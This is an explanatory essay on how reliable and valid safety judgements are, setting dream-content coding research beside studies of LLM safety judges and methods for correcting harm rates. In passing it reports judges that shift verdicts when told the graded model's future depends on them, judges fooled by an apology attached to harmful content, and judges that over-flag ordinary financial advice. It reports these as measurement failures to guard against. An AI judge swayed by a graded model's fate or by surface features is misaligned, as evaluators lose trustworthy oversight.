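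Models can nevertheless apply a detailed rubric more uniformly than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 labelled conversations using the same written definitions and were unanimous more often than three human annotators in each of three harm categories. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which the model majority and the human majority disagreed about intent, and found two kinds of mistake that the humans made repeatedly. The models therefore seem to agree more partly because they follow the definitions more closely. They could also agree partly because they misread the definitions in the same way, which a count of unanimous labels wouldn't reveal.

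Models disagree more on other material. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared LLM annotators on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety labels, and found that each pair gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the samples.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess answers in six languages. Some answers dealt with violence and crime, and others with automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly labelled them safe. This resembles the dispute between the psychiatrists. Taking the majority label wouldn't settle whether chatbots should give financial advice.

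The researchers also compared each judge's labels for the same answer in different languages. On the second group, Command-A's safety labels matched 98.7 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same label. GPT-4o mini's labels matched every time, which left alpha undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that LLMs are poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields. Their data can't establish this, because they had no human labels, and a low alpha with so few "unsafe" labels mostly shows that the sample was a weak test. Labels varied more for the answers about violence and crime, where alpha was 0.75 or higher for four of the six judges.

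### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even when its temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, is set to zero. Many evaluators assume this can't happen, because at zero the model should always choose the likeliest word. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption with evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature, so the provider's default of 1 applied, and some borderline answers passed in one run and failed in the next. The least stable ones split almost evenly between passing and failing over 20 runs. With the temperature at zero, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline answers still changed. Some newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting.

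Tamba studied borderline answers, so verdicts on ordinary answers should be more stable. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier models change 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts in repeated trials.

Many individual verdicts can change while the total number of passes stays about the same. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in wargames, using a panel of judges changed 40 rulings but altered the number of passes by only 8. If every ruling was either a pass or a fail, 24 changed in one direction and 16 in the other. With the study's least structured judging method, rerunning the same judge changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's model.

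Lowering a judge's temperature can make its harm rate less accurate. Suppose a judge assigns each of 100 borderline answers a 60 percent probability of being unsafe, and human coders find 60 of them unsafe. At a temperature of 1, the judge flags about 60 answers, though not the same ones in each run. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the more likely label and flags all 100, so its harm rate is 40 percentage points too high. It still does slightly better on individual answers, matching the coders on 60 of them, compared with about 52 at a temperature of 1.

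*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) illustrates the difference between repeatability and accuracy. The researchers ran a judge five times on each of 30 answers with known levels of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of an answer's scores from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between the average score and the true level stayed at about 0.88. The ranking was made easier by the use of three widely separated levels. Averaging five runs also removed much of the randomness, all of which would remain if an evaluator ran the judge only once.

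Norman and colleagues found the opposite combination, a judge that was highly repeatable but inaccurate. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for either position should choose the first answer half of the time. Position bias is the distance from one half:

| Judge | Repeatability (alpha between runs, MT-Bench) | Position bias | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | Kappa on JudgeBench |
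|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.19 | 19% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 4% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 11% | 0.61 |

Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, so consistently that it was the most repeatable judge tested. A safety judge that labels one answer at a time can't favour a position, but it can respond just as consistently to other irrelevant features, such as an apology or the answer's length. Repeatable judges aren't necessarily biased, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 show. But an evaluator who chose by repeatability alone would pick Qwen 3 8B, which had the third lowest kappa of the 21 judges on JudgeBench.

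## Can raters agree and still measure the wrong thing?

Two raters who agree on every item could have any accuracy from zero to 100 percent. Disagreement, however, limits how accurate they can be on average. If two raters label 100 answers safe or unsafe and disagree about 20, exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 20. They have made at least 20 errors in 200 labels, so their average accuracy is at most 90 percent.

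A similar limit applies to scores on a scale. The usual statistical limit is a little looser than the one in *Dream content analysis*, which says a scale's validity can't exceed its reliability. If two raters' scores correlate only because both raters pick up the same real quality, that correlation is the product of each rater's correlation with the quality. So if the two coders whose realism ratings correlated at 0.38 were equally good, each could have correlated with the dreams' true realism at about 0.62 (0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.38). But the scores of raters who share a mistaken idea will also correlate, and then this calculation overstates the raters' accuracy.

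### The castration scales

Hall and Van de Castle's system includes three scales based on Freud's theory of the castration complex. In the theory, boys fear losing the penis, while girls feel that they have already lost theirs and envy boys. The scales turn these ideas into events that a coder can look for, which Domhoff lists:

| Scale | What counts |
|---|---|
| Castration anxiety | An injury or threat to the dreamer's body; an injury to or loss of the dreamer's animal or possession, or the threat of one; the dreamer can't use a gun, machine or vehicle; a man turns into a woman, acquires a woman's secondary sexual characteristics or wears women's clothes |
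| Castration wish | The same events, when they happen to someone else |
| Penis envy | The dreamer acquires a "phallic" object; the dreamer admires a man's body or possessions; a woman turns into a man or acquires male secondary sexual characteristics |

Coders can apply these rules without believing in the castration complex. If a dreamer can't start the car, two coders can easily agree to record castration anxiety, because they only have to agree that the car wouldn't start.

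In 1965, Hall and Van de Castle reported the sex differences that the theory predicts. Significantly more men showed castration anxiety, and significantly more women showed castration wish and penis envy. They then tried to repeat the result with the larger sample they used for their norms, 500 dreams from each sex. Only the difference in castration anxiety appeared again. They found penis envy in 25 of the men's dreams and 13 of the women's, and castration wish in 45 of the men's and 39 of the women's.

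The reversal in penis envy is stronger evidence than the one in castration wish. The 45 to 39 split in castration wish is well within chance, so that difference is better described as having disappeared. The split in penis envy is wider but rests on only 38 dreams, and 38 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time. The data don't show that men have more penis envy, but they do count against a theory that predicted clear differences in the other direction.

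Even the successful prediction only weakly supports the theory, because a more ordinary explanation predicts the same result. In the norms, men's dreams contain more physical aggression than women's. Some of that aggression doesn't involve the dreamer, but more of it will usually mean more threats to the dreamer's body, and every such threat counts as castration anxiety. Separating the two explanations would require a prediction that only the castration theory makes.

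Other uses of the scales didn't support their validity. In a 1981 study by Nathan, women in traditional societies with strong male dominance scored higher on penis envy than women in more egalitarian ones. Domhoff suggests that the scale was picking up differences in power. This is plausible, since a woman who admires a man's possessions may simply want what he is allowed to own. Gillespie describes another use, although Domhoff calls Nathan's study the only other use of any of the scales. Hall included all three scales among the 46 measures in his 1966 study of psychiatric patients, and none of the three distinguished the patient groups.

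Domhoff concludes that the scales have no future, but he finds some reassurance in the fact that the coding was objective enough to produce results its inventors didn't expect. Reis's Oedipus item could not have done this, because a rating that is the same for everyone can't contradict a prediction about who will score higher. Reliable coding also made the failure informative, because if coders had disagreed about which dreams contained a lost possession, nobody would know whether the theory or the coding was wrong.

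A collection of experimental studies of Freudian theories reprinted the 1965 paper as *An empirical investigation of the castration complex in dreams* (1973), seven years after the norms appeared.

### What the "masochism" scale counted

Beck and Hurvich's masochism scale had both high agreement and some outside evidence in its favour. They defined masochism as a need to suffer. According to Gillespie, they built the scoring manual by comparing several hundred dreams of depressed and non-depressed patients and looking for content that both reflected this need and differed between the groups. Beck and Hurvich then agreed on 95 percent of dreams.

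A scale built this way will tend to separate the patients whose dreams were used to build it. Beck and Ward's study two years later was a better test, because they used new patients and measured depression separately, with a questionnaire and clinicians' ratings. The more depressed patients again reported more "masochistic" dreams. This is good evidence that the score is related to depression. It is hardly evidence of a need to suffer, because the scale counts experiences such as discomfort, rejection, punishment and getting lost, which people can dream about without wanting them.

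In 1972, Clark and four colleagues coded two samples of dreams with both the masochism scale and three ordinary Hall and Van de Castle categories: failures, misfortunes, and aggressions in which the dreamer is the victim. Domhoff reports that the three categories accounted for the masochism findings and also caught several elements that the scale missed. This result doesn't rule out a need to suffer behind some of these dreams, but a researcher who has only the masochism score can't distinguish that need from a run of bad luck.

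The scale's name can make an ordinary result look strange. In 1992, Rosalind Cartwright used the scale and concluded that divorced women who weren't depressed were more masochistic than divorced men who were. Domhoff explains this with the plain categories. In dreams, women are slightly more likely than men to fail at what they attempt and to be victims of aggression, while misfortunes occur in 33 percent of women's dreams and 36 percent of men's. Saying that women dream a little more often of failing and being attacked is much less surprising than saying that they are more masochistic, although both could describe the same codings.

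The score is also a limited measure of depression. Beck and Ward noted that patients whose depression came and went had such dreams just as often between episodes, and that many people who had never been depressed reported having them frequently. They thought the dreams reflected lasting traits of people who may become depressed. Researchers kept using the name, and *Masochistic dreams* (Bears et al., 2000) compared the dreams of 60 depressed people with those of 60 people with no history of major depression.

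### The same dreams, three emotion scores

In the monster example, two coders agree on an emotion score of zero for a dreamer who is running for their life. In 1998, Schredl and Doll studied how often such mismatches occur by measuring the emotions in 133 dreams in three ways. The dreamers rated their own positive and negative emotions from none to strong, a judge rated the written reports on similar scales, and coders applied the Hall and Van de Castle rules, which count the emotions that a report mentions.

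| | Dreamer | Judge | Hall and Van de Castle rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 0.8% | 13.5% | 57.9% |
| Balanced | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Mostly negative | 50.4% | 56.4% | 26.3% |
| Mostly positive | 36.8% | 21.1% | 9.0% |

The percentages for "no emotion" correspond to 1, 18 and 77 dreams. Coders in the same study agreed on 93 to 98 percent of their emotion classifications, so a reliability check would not have shown that the dreamers had felt something in nearly all of the 77.

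The choice of method also affects how unpleasant dreams seem to be. Mostly negative dreams outnumbered mostly positive ones by about 1.4 to 1 in the dreamers' ratings, 2.7 to 1 in the judge's ratings, and 2.9 to 1 under the Hall and Van de Castle rules. The judge seems to have overlooked pleasant feelings more often than unpleasant ones. That makes sense if dreamers take it for granted that a day at the beach was nice and so don't mention it.

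A researcher could still use the judge's ratings to find out which dreams were more emotional than others, but not to estimate how many dreams contain emotion. The ratings correlated with the dreamers' own at 0.67 for negative emotions and 0.56 for positive ones, which is almost as high as two judges usually correlate with each other on these scales. Other qualities are harder to judge from a report. In a 1985 study by Riemann and colleagues, dreamers' and judges' ratings correlated at only 0.31 for anxiety and for aggression.

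The dreamers' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. People rate their dreams from memory after waking, and may add feelings they didn't have in the dream. Dreamers who know they will rate their emotions may also look harder for them. Still, the dreamer can judge better than anyone else whether the monster was frightening, and a few false memories can't explain the gap between 1 and 77 dreams.

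Larger studies have found the same pattern. In *Measuring emotions in dreams*, Röver and Schredl compared the two kinds of rating for 1,207 dreams from 413 people. The judge again underestimated emotions, especially positive ones. In *How You Measure Is What You Get*, Sikka, Feilhauer and colleagues (2017) collected dreams from 44 people for three weeks and found that self-ratings and outside ratings can lead to contradictory conclusions.

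Dreamers also leave colour out of their reports, as they do emotion. Schredl found that about 25 percent of diary reports mentioned a colour, but when he and his colleagues asked dreamers to list the coloured objects in their dreams, every dream had some. The question may have encouraged people to fill in colours they hadn't noticed. Even so, coders who agreed that three-quarters of dreams were colourless would have been measuring how often people mention colour rather than how often they dream in it.

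Two scales can also share a name without measuring quite the same thing. In 1975, Hauri compared 23 scales by different researchers on the same 100 dreams. Scales for similar qualities, such as how dreamlike a dream was, correlated at only about 0.5, so each accounted for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the other. *Dream content analysis* suggests that each scale may measure something specific.

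Unreliable scoring probably explains part of the gap. In an earlier study by Hauri and two colleagues, 17 scales had reliability coefficients between 0.59 and 0.69. If the 1975 scales had a reliability of 0.64, two scales for the same quality would correlate at no more than 0.64. Dividing 0.5 by 0.64 gives an estimated correlation of 0.78 between the qualities themselves. The scales would then share about 60 percent of what they measured, which is well over a quarter but still too little to treat them as interchangeable.

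### Judging the apology instead of the answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether LLM judges measure safety or something that usually comes with it. They had each judge compare answers from different models, and also compare an answer with a copy that differed only in an opening apology saying that a chatbot couldn't respond to this. In one example, the apology came before ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. Both versions contained the same tweets, so the correct verdict was a tie, which the judge could choose.

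The table shows the apologetic copy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, for six of the 11 judges. It also shows how much the apology changed a model's win rate in the more realistic comparison between two models.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology effect, same answer | Apology effect, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
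| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy nearly every time. That preference is too consistent to be justified by an apology making a bad answer slightly better by signalling disapproval, though this might justify an occasional preference. The effect was much smaller when the answers came from two models, probably because the judge could use other differences between them. But 15 points is still more than enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

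The judges' agreement with people didn't reveal this problem. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement of the 11 judges, but the apology barely affected its judgments. Across all 11, agreement had a correlation of about +0.5 with the size of the apology effect on identical answers, so the judges that agreed more with people were, if anything, more affected by the apology. Without Command R Plus, the correlation falls to about +0.2, and with so few judges the true correlation may be zero. These results give no reason to think that high agreement protects against this kind of error.

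A judge can agree closely with human labels just by checking for an apology, because safe answers often contain one. Suppose a validation set has 500 safe answers, of which 400 begin with an apology, and 500 unsafe ones, of which 50 do. A judge that labels an answer safe if it begins with an apology and unsafe otherwise will get 400 safe answers and 450 unsafe ones right, matching the human labels 85 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Two such judges would agree with each other perfectly. If the next model complies with every harmful request but apologises first, both judges will report a harm rate of zero.

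The judges' low agreement with humans may partly reflect different standards, since the annotators had detailed training on what counted as safe, while the judges received only a short instruction and a few examples. Different standards don't explain the apology effect, because no reasonable standard makes the same ten tweets much safer after an apology. The judges are also older models, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

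### Judging by a different policy

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges apply the evaluator's rules at all. Thirteen judges received a written policy and labeled users' requests safe or unsafe. The policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. Neutral information was safe on every topic except child sexual abuse. The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and many of the safe ones closely resembled unsafe ones.

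The researchers first removed the policy from the prompt, which changed the judges' accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The judges apparently already had a notion of safety close to the policy's, so their accuracy couldn't be used to tell whether they had applied the policy.

They then changed the policy in two ways. The first change made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The second made any mention of the five topics unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. Following the new rules would have changed over 15 percent of the judges' verdicts, but on average the judges changed about 5 percent. In a set of 1,000 requests, about 100 labels would still follow the old policy even if every change was correct. Under the stricter policy, all of these would be violations the judge missed.

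To test whether the word "unsafe" was interfering with the judges' verdicts, Alloula and colleagues used a prompt that didn't mention safety and asked the judges to sort the requests into classes 1 and 2. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. The next table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50 percent.

| Policy | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
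|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |

The neutral labels restored all of the lost accuracy for the first changed policy but barely helped for the second. When the judges assessed models' answers as well as the requests, accuracy under the second policy fell from 68.4 to 49.4 percent. Many of the extra changes must have been wrong, so the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of whether a judge follows a policy, and an evaluator has to check whether the right verdicts changed.

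The two prompts also differed in their instructions, not just their labels. For each topic, the version with classes 1 and 2 listed the content that belonged in each class, while the safety version described levels of severity. Clearer instructions may account for some of the improvement. They made little difference under the original policy, but the judges didn't need any instructions there.

A deliberately absurd policy, under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, gives better evidence that the obstacle was training and not general confusion. Most judges scored above 95 percent when applying it to texts about sport and other harmless subjects. The researchers then applied it to the original requests, which were all safe under this policy because none mentioned sport. The Claude models, Tiny Aya and the specialised safety judge Nemotron got more than 15 percent of them wrong. A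 judge that labels a request for abuse material unsafe regardless of the policy may be a good filter in a product, where users might try to rewrite the rules, but it is a poor measuring instrument for anyone whose policy differs from the one it learned.

GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, but adaptability wasn't significantly related to agreement with human labels. Alloula and colleagues also cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some of the four judges adapted when a strict definition of safety became more lenient. The safest conclusion is that an evaluator with an unusual policy can't assume a judge will follow it. A judge that ignores a conventional policy may still give mostly correct labels.

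### Is agreement with people a test of validity?

Some safety papers treat agreement between raters as evidence of validity. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle images recognise danger from the context of a conversation, has an appendix on the validity of its judge. The appendix reports one study of the judge's agreement with human annotators and another of whether the judge repeats its own scores. *Chain of Risk* relies on agreement when it calls its judges a reliable proxy for human safety judgments.

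A judge's agreement with people can be evidence that its scores are valid, but giving the same score twice is not. If "unsafe" means what trained people would call unsafe, their labels are the standard, and a judge that matches them labels those answers correctly. It may still be wrong about other answers. A judge that relies on apologies and one that detects harm can match the same human labels equally well and then give opposite verdicts on the next model's answers. This may partly explain why the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so badly on suspicious answers.

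Agreement between average scores is even weaker evidence. For GPT-4.1, *MTMCS-Bench* compares the judge's average safety scores of 2.77 and 3.01 with human averages of 2.81 and 3.00. These averages are very close, but so were the two dream coders' totals of 45 and 46 aggressions, and those coders often disagreed about individual aggressions.

People can also share the judge's mistakes, for example when both follow a rubric that counts ordinary security advice as unsafe.

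### Tests that can tell the difference

The apology experiment uses a controlled edit. The researcher changes one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect the verdict, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the verdict changes. Any change is an error, so no human labels are needed to detect it. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes, such as to an answer's style, can shift safety judges' results by up to 0.24.

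Researchers can also edit the judge's instructions. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses the same but told the judge how its verdicts would affect the future of the model it was grading. This systematically changed the judge's assessments. A safety judge should give the same response the same label whether or not the developer plans to withdraw the model that wrote it.

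A judge that labels everything safe would pass all of these tests, so an evaluator also needs edits that should change the verdict, such as adding working instructions to a refusal or removing them from a harmful answer. An original answer and its edited version are more informative than two unrelated answers, because the judge can't get both right by relying on a feature they share.

Sometimes the evaluator can give the judge more information instead of changing the answer. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the judges were unlikely to know. Adding an explanation raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, while adding one from a different request made little difference, so the judges were evidently using the explanation's content, not just reacting to a longer prompt. But the benefit varied, and the correct explanation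 made Qwen3 slightly worse.

Changing the policy tests whether the judge is applying the evaluator's definition or its own, which editing the answers can't do. The evaluator needs to know the correct label under both policies. Alloula and colleagues could derive these labels because their annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity separately, so a new policy only required a new rule for combining the two. A dataset with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would need new human labels for every policy change.

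The most direct test compares the score with something outside the text. Dream researchers have used the dreamer's own ratings, a depression questionnaire and many personality tests. *The Continuity Between Dreams and Waking Life in Individuals and Groups* reports little evidence of strong correlations between dream content and standard personality questionnaires. This could be because the dream scores are poor, the questionnaires are poor, or dreams have little to do with what the questionnaires measure. An outside measure is most useful when researchers have good reason to expect a close connection, as they do between a dreamer's fear and a score for fear.

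For AI agents, safety evaluators can sometimes compare the judge's verdict with a software record of what the agent did. Written advice is harder to check, because its harm depends on what a reader could do with it. In the email case, an evaluator could give the chatbot's answer to one group of volunteers and nothing to another, then ask both groups to get into a test account. If the answer didn't affect how often they succeeded, a judge that labelled it "meaningful help" would be wrong, however many coders agreed with it.

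## How should an evaluation check and correct its judge?

For each model under test, an evaluator should compare the judge's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen them, then correct the harm rate for the judge's errors. When harm is rare, this takes more human labels than most safety papers collect. The human labels alone may even give a more precise harm rate than the corrected judge does.

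### From rubric to human labels

First, two people draft a rubric, use it to label 30 to 50 answers separately, and look at where they differ. For the email answer, they might decide that advice on protecting your own account doesn't count as meaningful help unless it includes steps for getting into someone else's. They then test the revised rules on fresh answers, and stop when the remaining disagreements come from hard cases rather than gaps in the rules. The answers used in this pilot should stay out of the validation set, as *Dream content analysis* advises for dream scales.

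At least two coders then label a new set of answers without seeing each other's labels, the judge's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote each answer. The evaluator calculates their agreement before they discuss any labels. If agreement is low, the rubric needs more work, because a judge can't match coders who disagree with each other.

Next, the coders discuss their differences and agree on a label for each answer. A third person decides the cases they can't settle. The evaluator also keeps the original labels, which show whether the judge tends to side with the stricter coder. Readers who think one coder's objection is enough to make an answer unsafe can use them to recalculate the harm rate.

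When harm is rare, a few careless human labels can make a judge look much less sensitive than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the coders recognise all 50 but mislabel 2 percent of the safe ones (19 outputs) as unsafe. A perfect judge would then seem to catch only 50 of 69 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 72 percent. Someone should therefore recheck every output that either coder called unsafe, mixed with some that both called safe so that the checker can't guess the earlier labels.

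The evaluator brings in the judge only after that. An evaluator who still wants to improve the judge's prompt should use some of the labelled answers to do so and save the rest for one final comparison.

Ideally, the saved answers would cover every combination of tested model and type of harm, but the number of labels needed grows quickly. With four models and five types of harm, finding 50 unsafe answers for each of the 20 combinations would mean labelling about 20,000 answers if 5 percent are unsafe. It is more realistic to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, and to use the types of harm to look for gross failures, such as a judge that misses most dangerous financial advice.

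A judge that scores several criteria needs a check on each, because its reliability can differ widely between them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges six yes-or-no questions about every answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alpha between languages was about 0.8 for whether the answer explained its decision, but below 0.2 for whether it took account of the user's culture.

### Finding enough unsafe outputs

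If 5 percent of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains only about five unsafe ones on average, and about one sample in eight contains two or fewer. If the judge catches four of five, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 96 percent. If it catches 42 of 50, as in the 1,000-output table, the range is still 71 to 92 percent. Halving the width of that range would take about 200 unsafe outputs, or a random sample of about 4,000.

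The obvious shortcut is to label more of the outputs that the judge flagged, since they contain most of the harm. Suppose the same judge scores 10,000 outputs, and coders label 200 of those it flagged and 200 of those it didn't, each chosen at random:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the test | 1,370 | 8,630 |
| Outputs the coders label | 200 | 200 |
| Outputs they find unsafe | 61 | 2 |
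| Outputs that each label stands for | 6.85 | 43.15 |
| Estimated unsafe outputs in the test | 418 | 86 |

The coders have found 63 unsafe outputs, where labeling 400 random outputs would have turned up about 20. But the sample contains far too few unflagged outputs, which is where the missed harms are, so the raw counts overstate the share of unsafe outputs the judge catches. They put it at 61 of 63, or 97 percent. Weighting each label by the number of outputs it stands for gives 418 out of 504, or 83 percent, which is about right. The same weights raise the estimated specificity from 59 percent to 90 percent and put the harm rate at 504 out of 10,000.

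Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the two unsafe outputs that the coders found among the unflagged ones. It would be 91 percent if they had found only one and 71 percent if they had found four. An evaluator who mainly worries about missed harms should label many more unflagged outputs. A second judge that flags outputs more readily can help choose them, as long as the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection.

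*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels only for flagged outputs. It corrects the judged rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that are correct. In the 1,000-output example, this gives 4.2 percent instead of the true 5 percent, because the correction removes false alarms but can't count the eight harms that the judge missed.

### Correcting the harm rate

A judge flags some outputs correctly and others by mistake, so its harm rate is the sum of two parts:

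judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For the 1,000 outputs, that is 0.84 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.137. An evaluator normally knows the judged rate and wants the true one. Solving for it gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.137 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.84 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.037 ÷ 0.74 = 0.05

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges. The correction is useful when the judge scores thousands of outputs that nobody has labelled. On outputs that people have already labelled, it only returns the rate they found.

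The corrected rate is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. With 950 safe outputs, the estimate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about two points. If the true specificity is 92 percent, the corrected harm rate is 7.5 percent, and if it is 88 percent, the rate is 2.4 percent. The formula can also give a negative rate, such as −2.7 percent if this judge flagged 8 percent of a new set of outputs. A result that far below zero suggests that the judge raises false alarms less often on the new outputs than on the labelled ones.

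The margin of error therefore has to include uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *R*(1 − *R*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*R* + *S* − 1)²

Here *p* is the judged rate on *n* outputs and *t* is the corrected rate. *S* is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ safe outputs, and *R* is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ unsafe ones. If the judge flags 13.7 percent of 10,000 new outputs, the corrected rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. More than 80 percent of the variance comes from the specificity term and 6 percent from the sensitivity term. When harm is rare, labeling more safe outputs therefore improves the estimated harm rate most, while labeling more unsafe outputs reveals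 more about what the judge misses.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. The researchers also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction brought the average win-rate estimates for six models close to those from human votes. But the 95 percent intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is far too wide to separate two models that differ by two points.

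Related outputs widen the margin further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used the correction to estimate how often different reviews contained similar items. The researchers calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. A safety evaluator who collects ten answers to each prompt should resample whole prompts for the same reason.

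### When human labels are enough

The coders' labels on 1,000 outputs already give a harm rate of 5 percent, with a margin of about 1.4 points. The corrected judge's margin is twice as wide. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, it does better only if the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent, even if the judge scores unlimited outputs. At a true rate of 5 percent and a sensitivity of 84 percent, their condition requires a specificity above about 97 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

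Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average prediction on the unlabelled items and subtract its average error on the labelled ones. For a harm rate, this means:

estimate = judged rate on unlabelled outputs − (judged rate − coders' rate on labelled outputs)

If the judge flags 14 percent of 10,000 new outputs, and it flagged 8.7 percentage points more of the labelled outputs than the coders did, the estimated harm rate is 5.3 percent. This method requires no assumption about how the judge errs. In its basic form, though, the labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same distribution, and the judge must be independent of the data. A validation set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers breaks the first condition unless the evaluator reweights it,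 and tuning the judge's prompt on the labelled answers breaks the second. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the labelled set to have a different harm rate, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

When predictions are inaccurate, the basic method can also do worse than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get. The next table compares the methods for 1,000 random outputs with human labels and 10,000 more with only the judge's labels, assuming the results in both sets match the running example.

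| Method | Harm rate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 13.7% | ±0.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.0% | ±2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% | ±2.0 |
| *PPI++* | 5.0% | ±1.2 |
| Human labels only | 5.0% | ±1.4 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin and is the only one that is wrong. Even with 10,000 extra verdicts from the judge, the best method barely improves on the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that explains why. The number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between predictions and labels. For this judge, the squared correlation is 0.22 at 5 percent prevalence, so it saves about a fifth of the labels. If half of the outputs were unsafe, the same judge would save more than half of them.

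A developer who only wants one model's overall harm rate might therefore do best to pay for human labels and publish the rate the coders found. The judge is more useful for finding harmful outputs among thousands, or for comparing many versions of a model during training, when nobody has time to label each one.

### Two equally safe models

Judge errors can distort a comparison between models more easily than a single harm rate. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 5 percent of the time, and the judge catches 84 percent of those answers for both. But the second model's safe answers contain more of the practical detail that a cautious judge tends to flag, so the judge's specificity is 95 percent on the first model and only 90 percent on the second.

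| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Judged harm rate | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Corrected with 90% for both | −1.4% | 5.0% |
| Corrected with 95% for both | 5.0% | 11.0% |

The judge creates a gap of nearly five points between equally safe models. Correcting both rates with the same specificity widens the gap, because the formula divides it by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is less than 1. This divisor, known as Youden's *J*, is 0.74 for a judge with 84 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and 0 for one whose verdicts are random.

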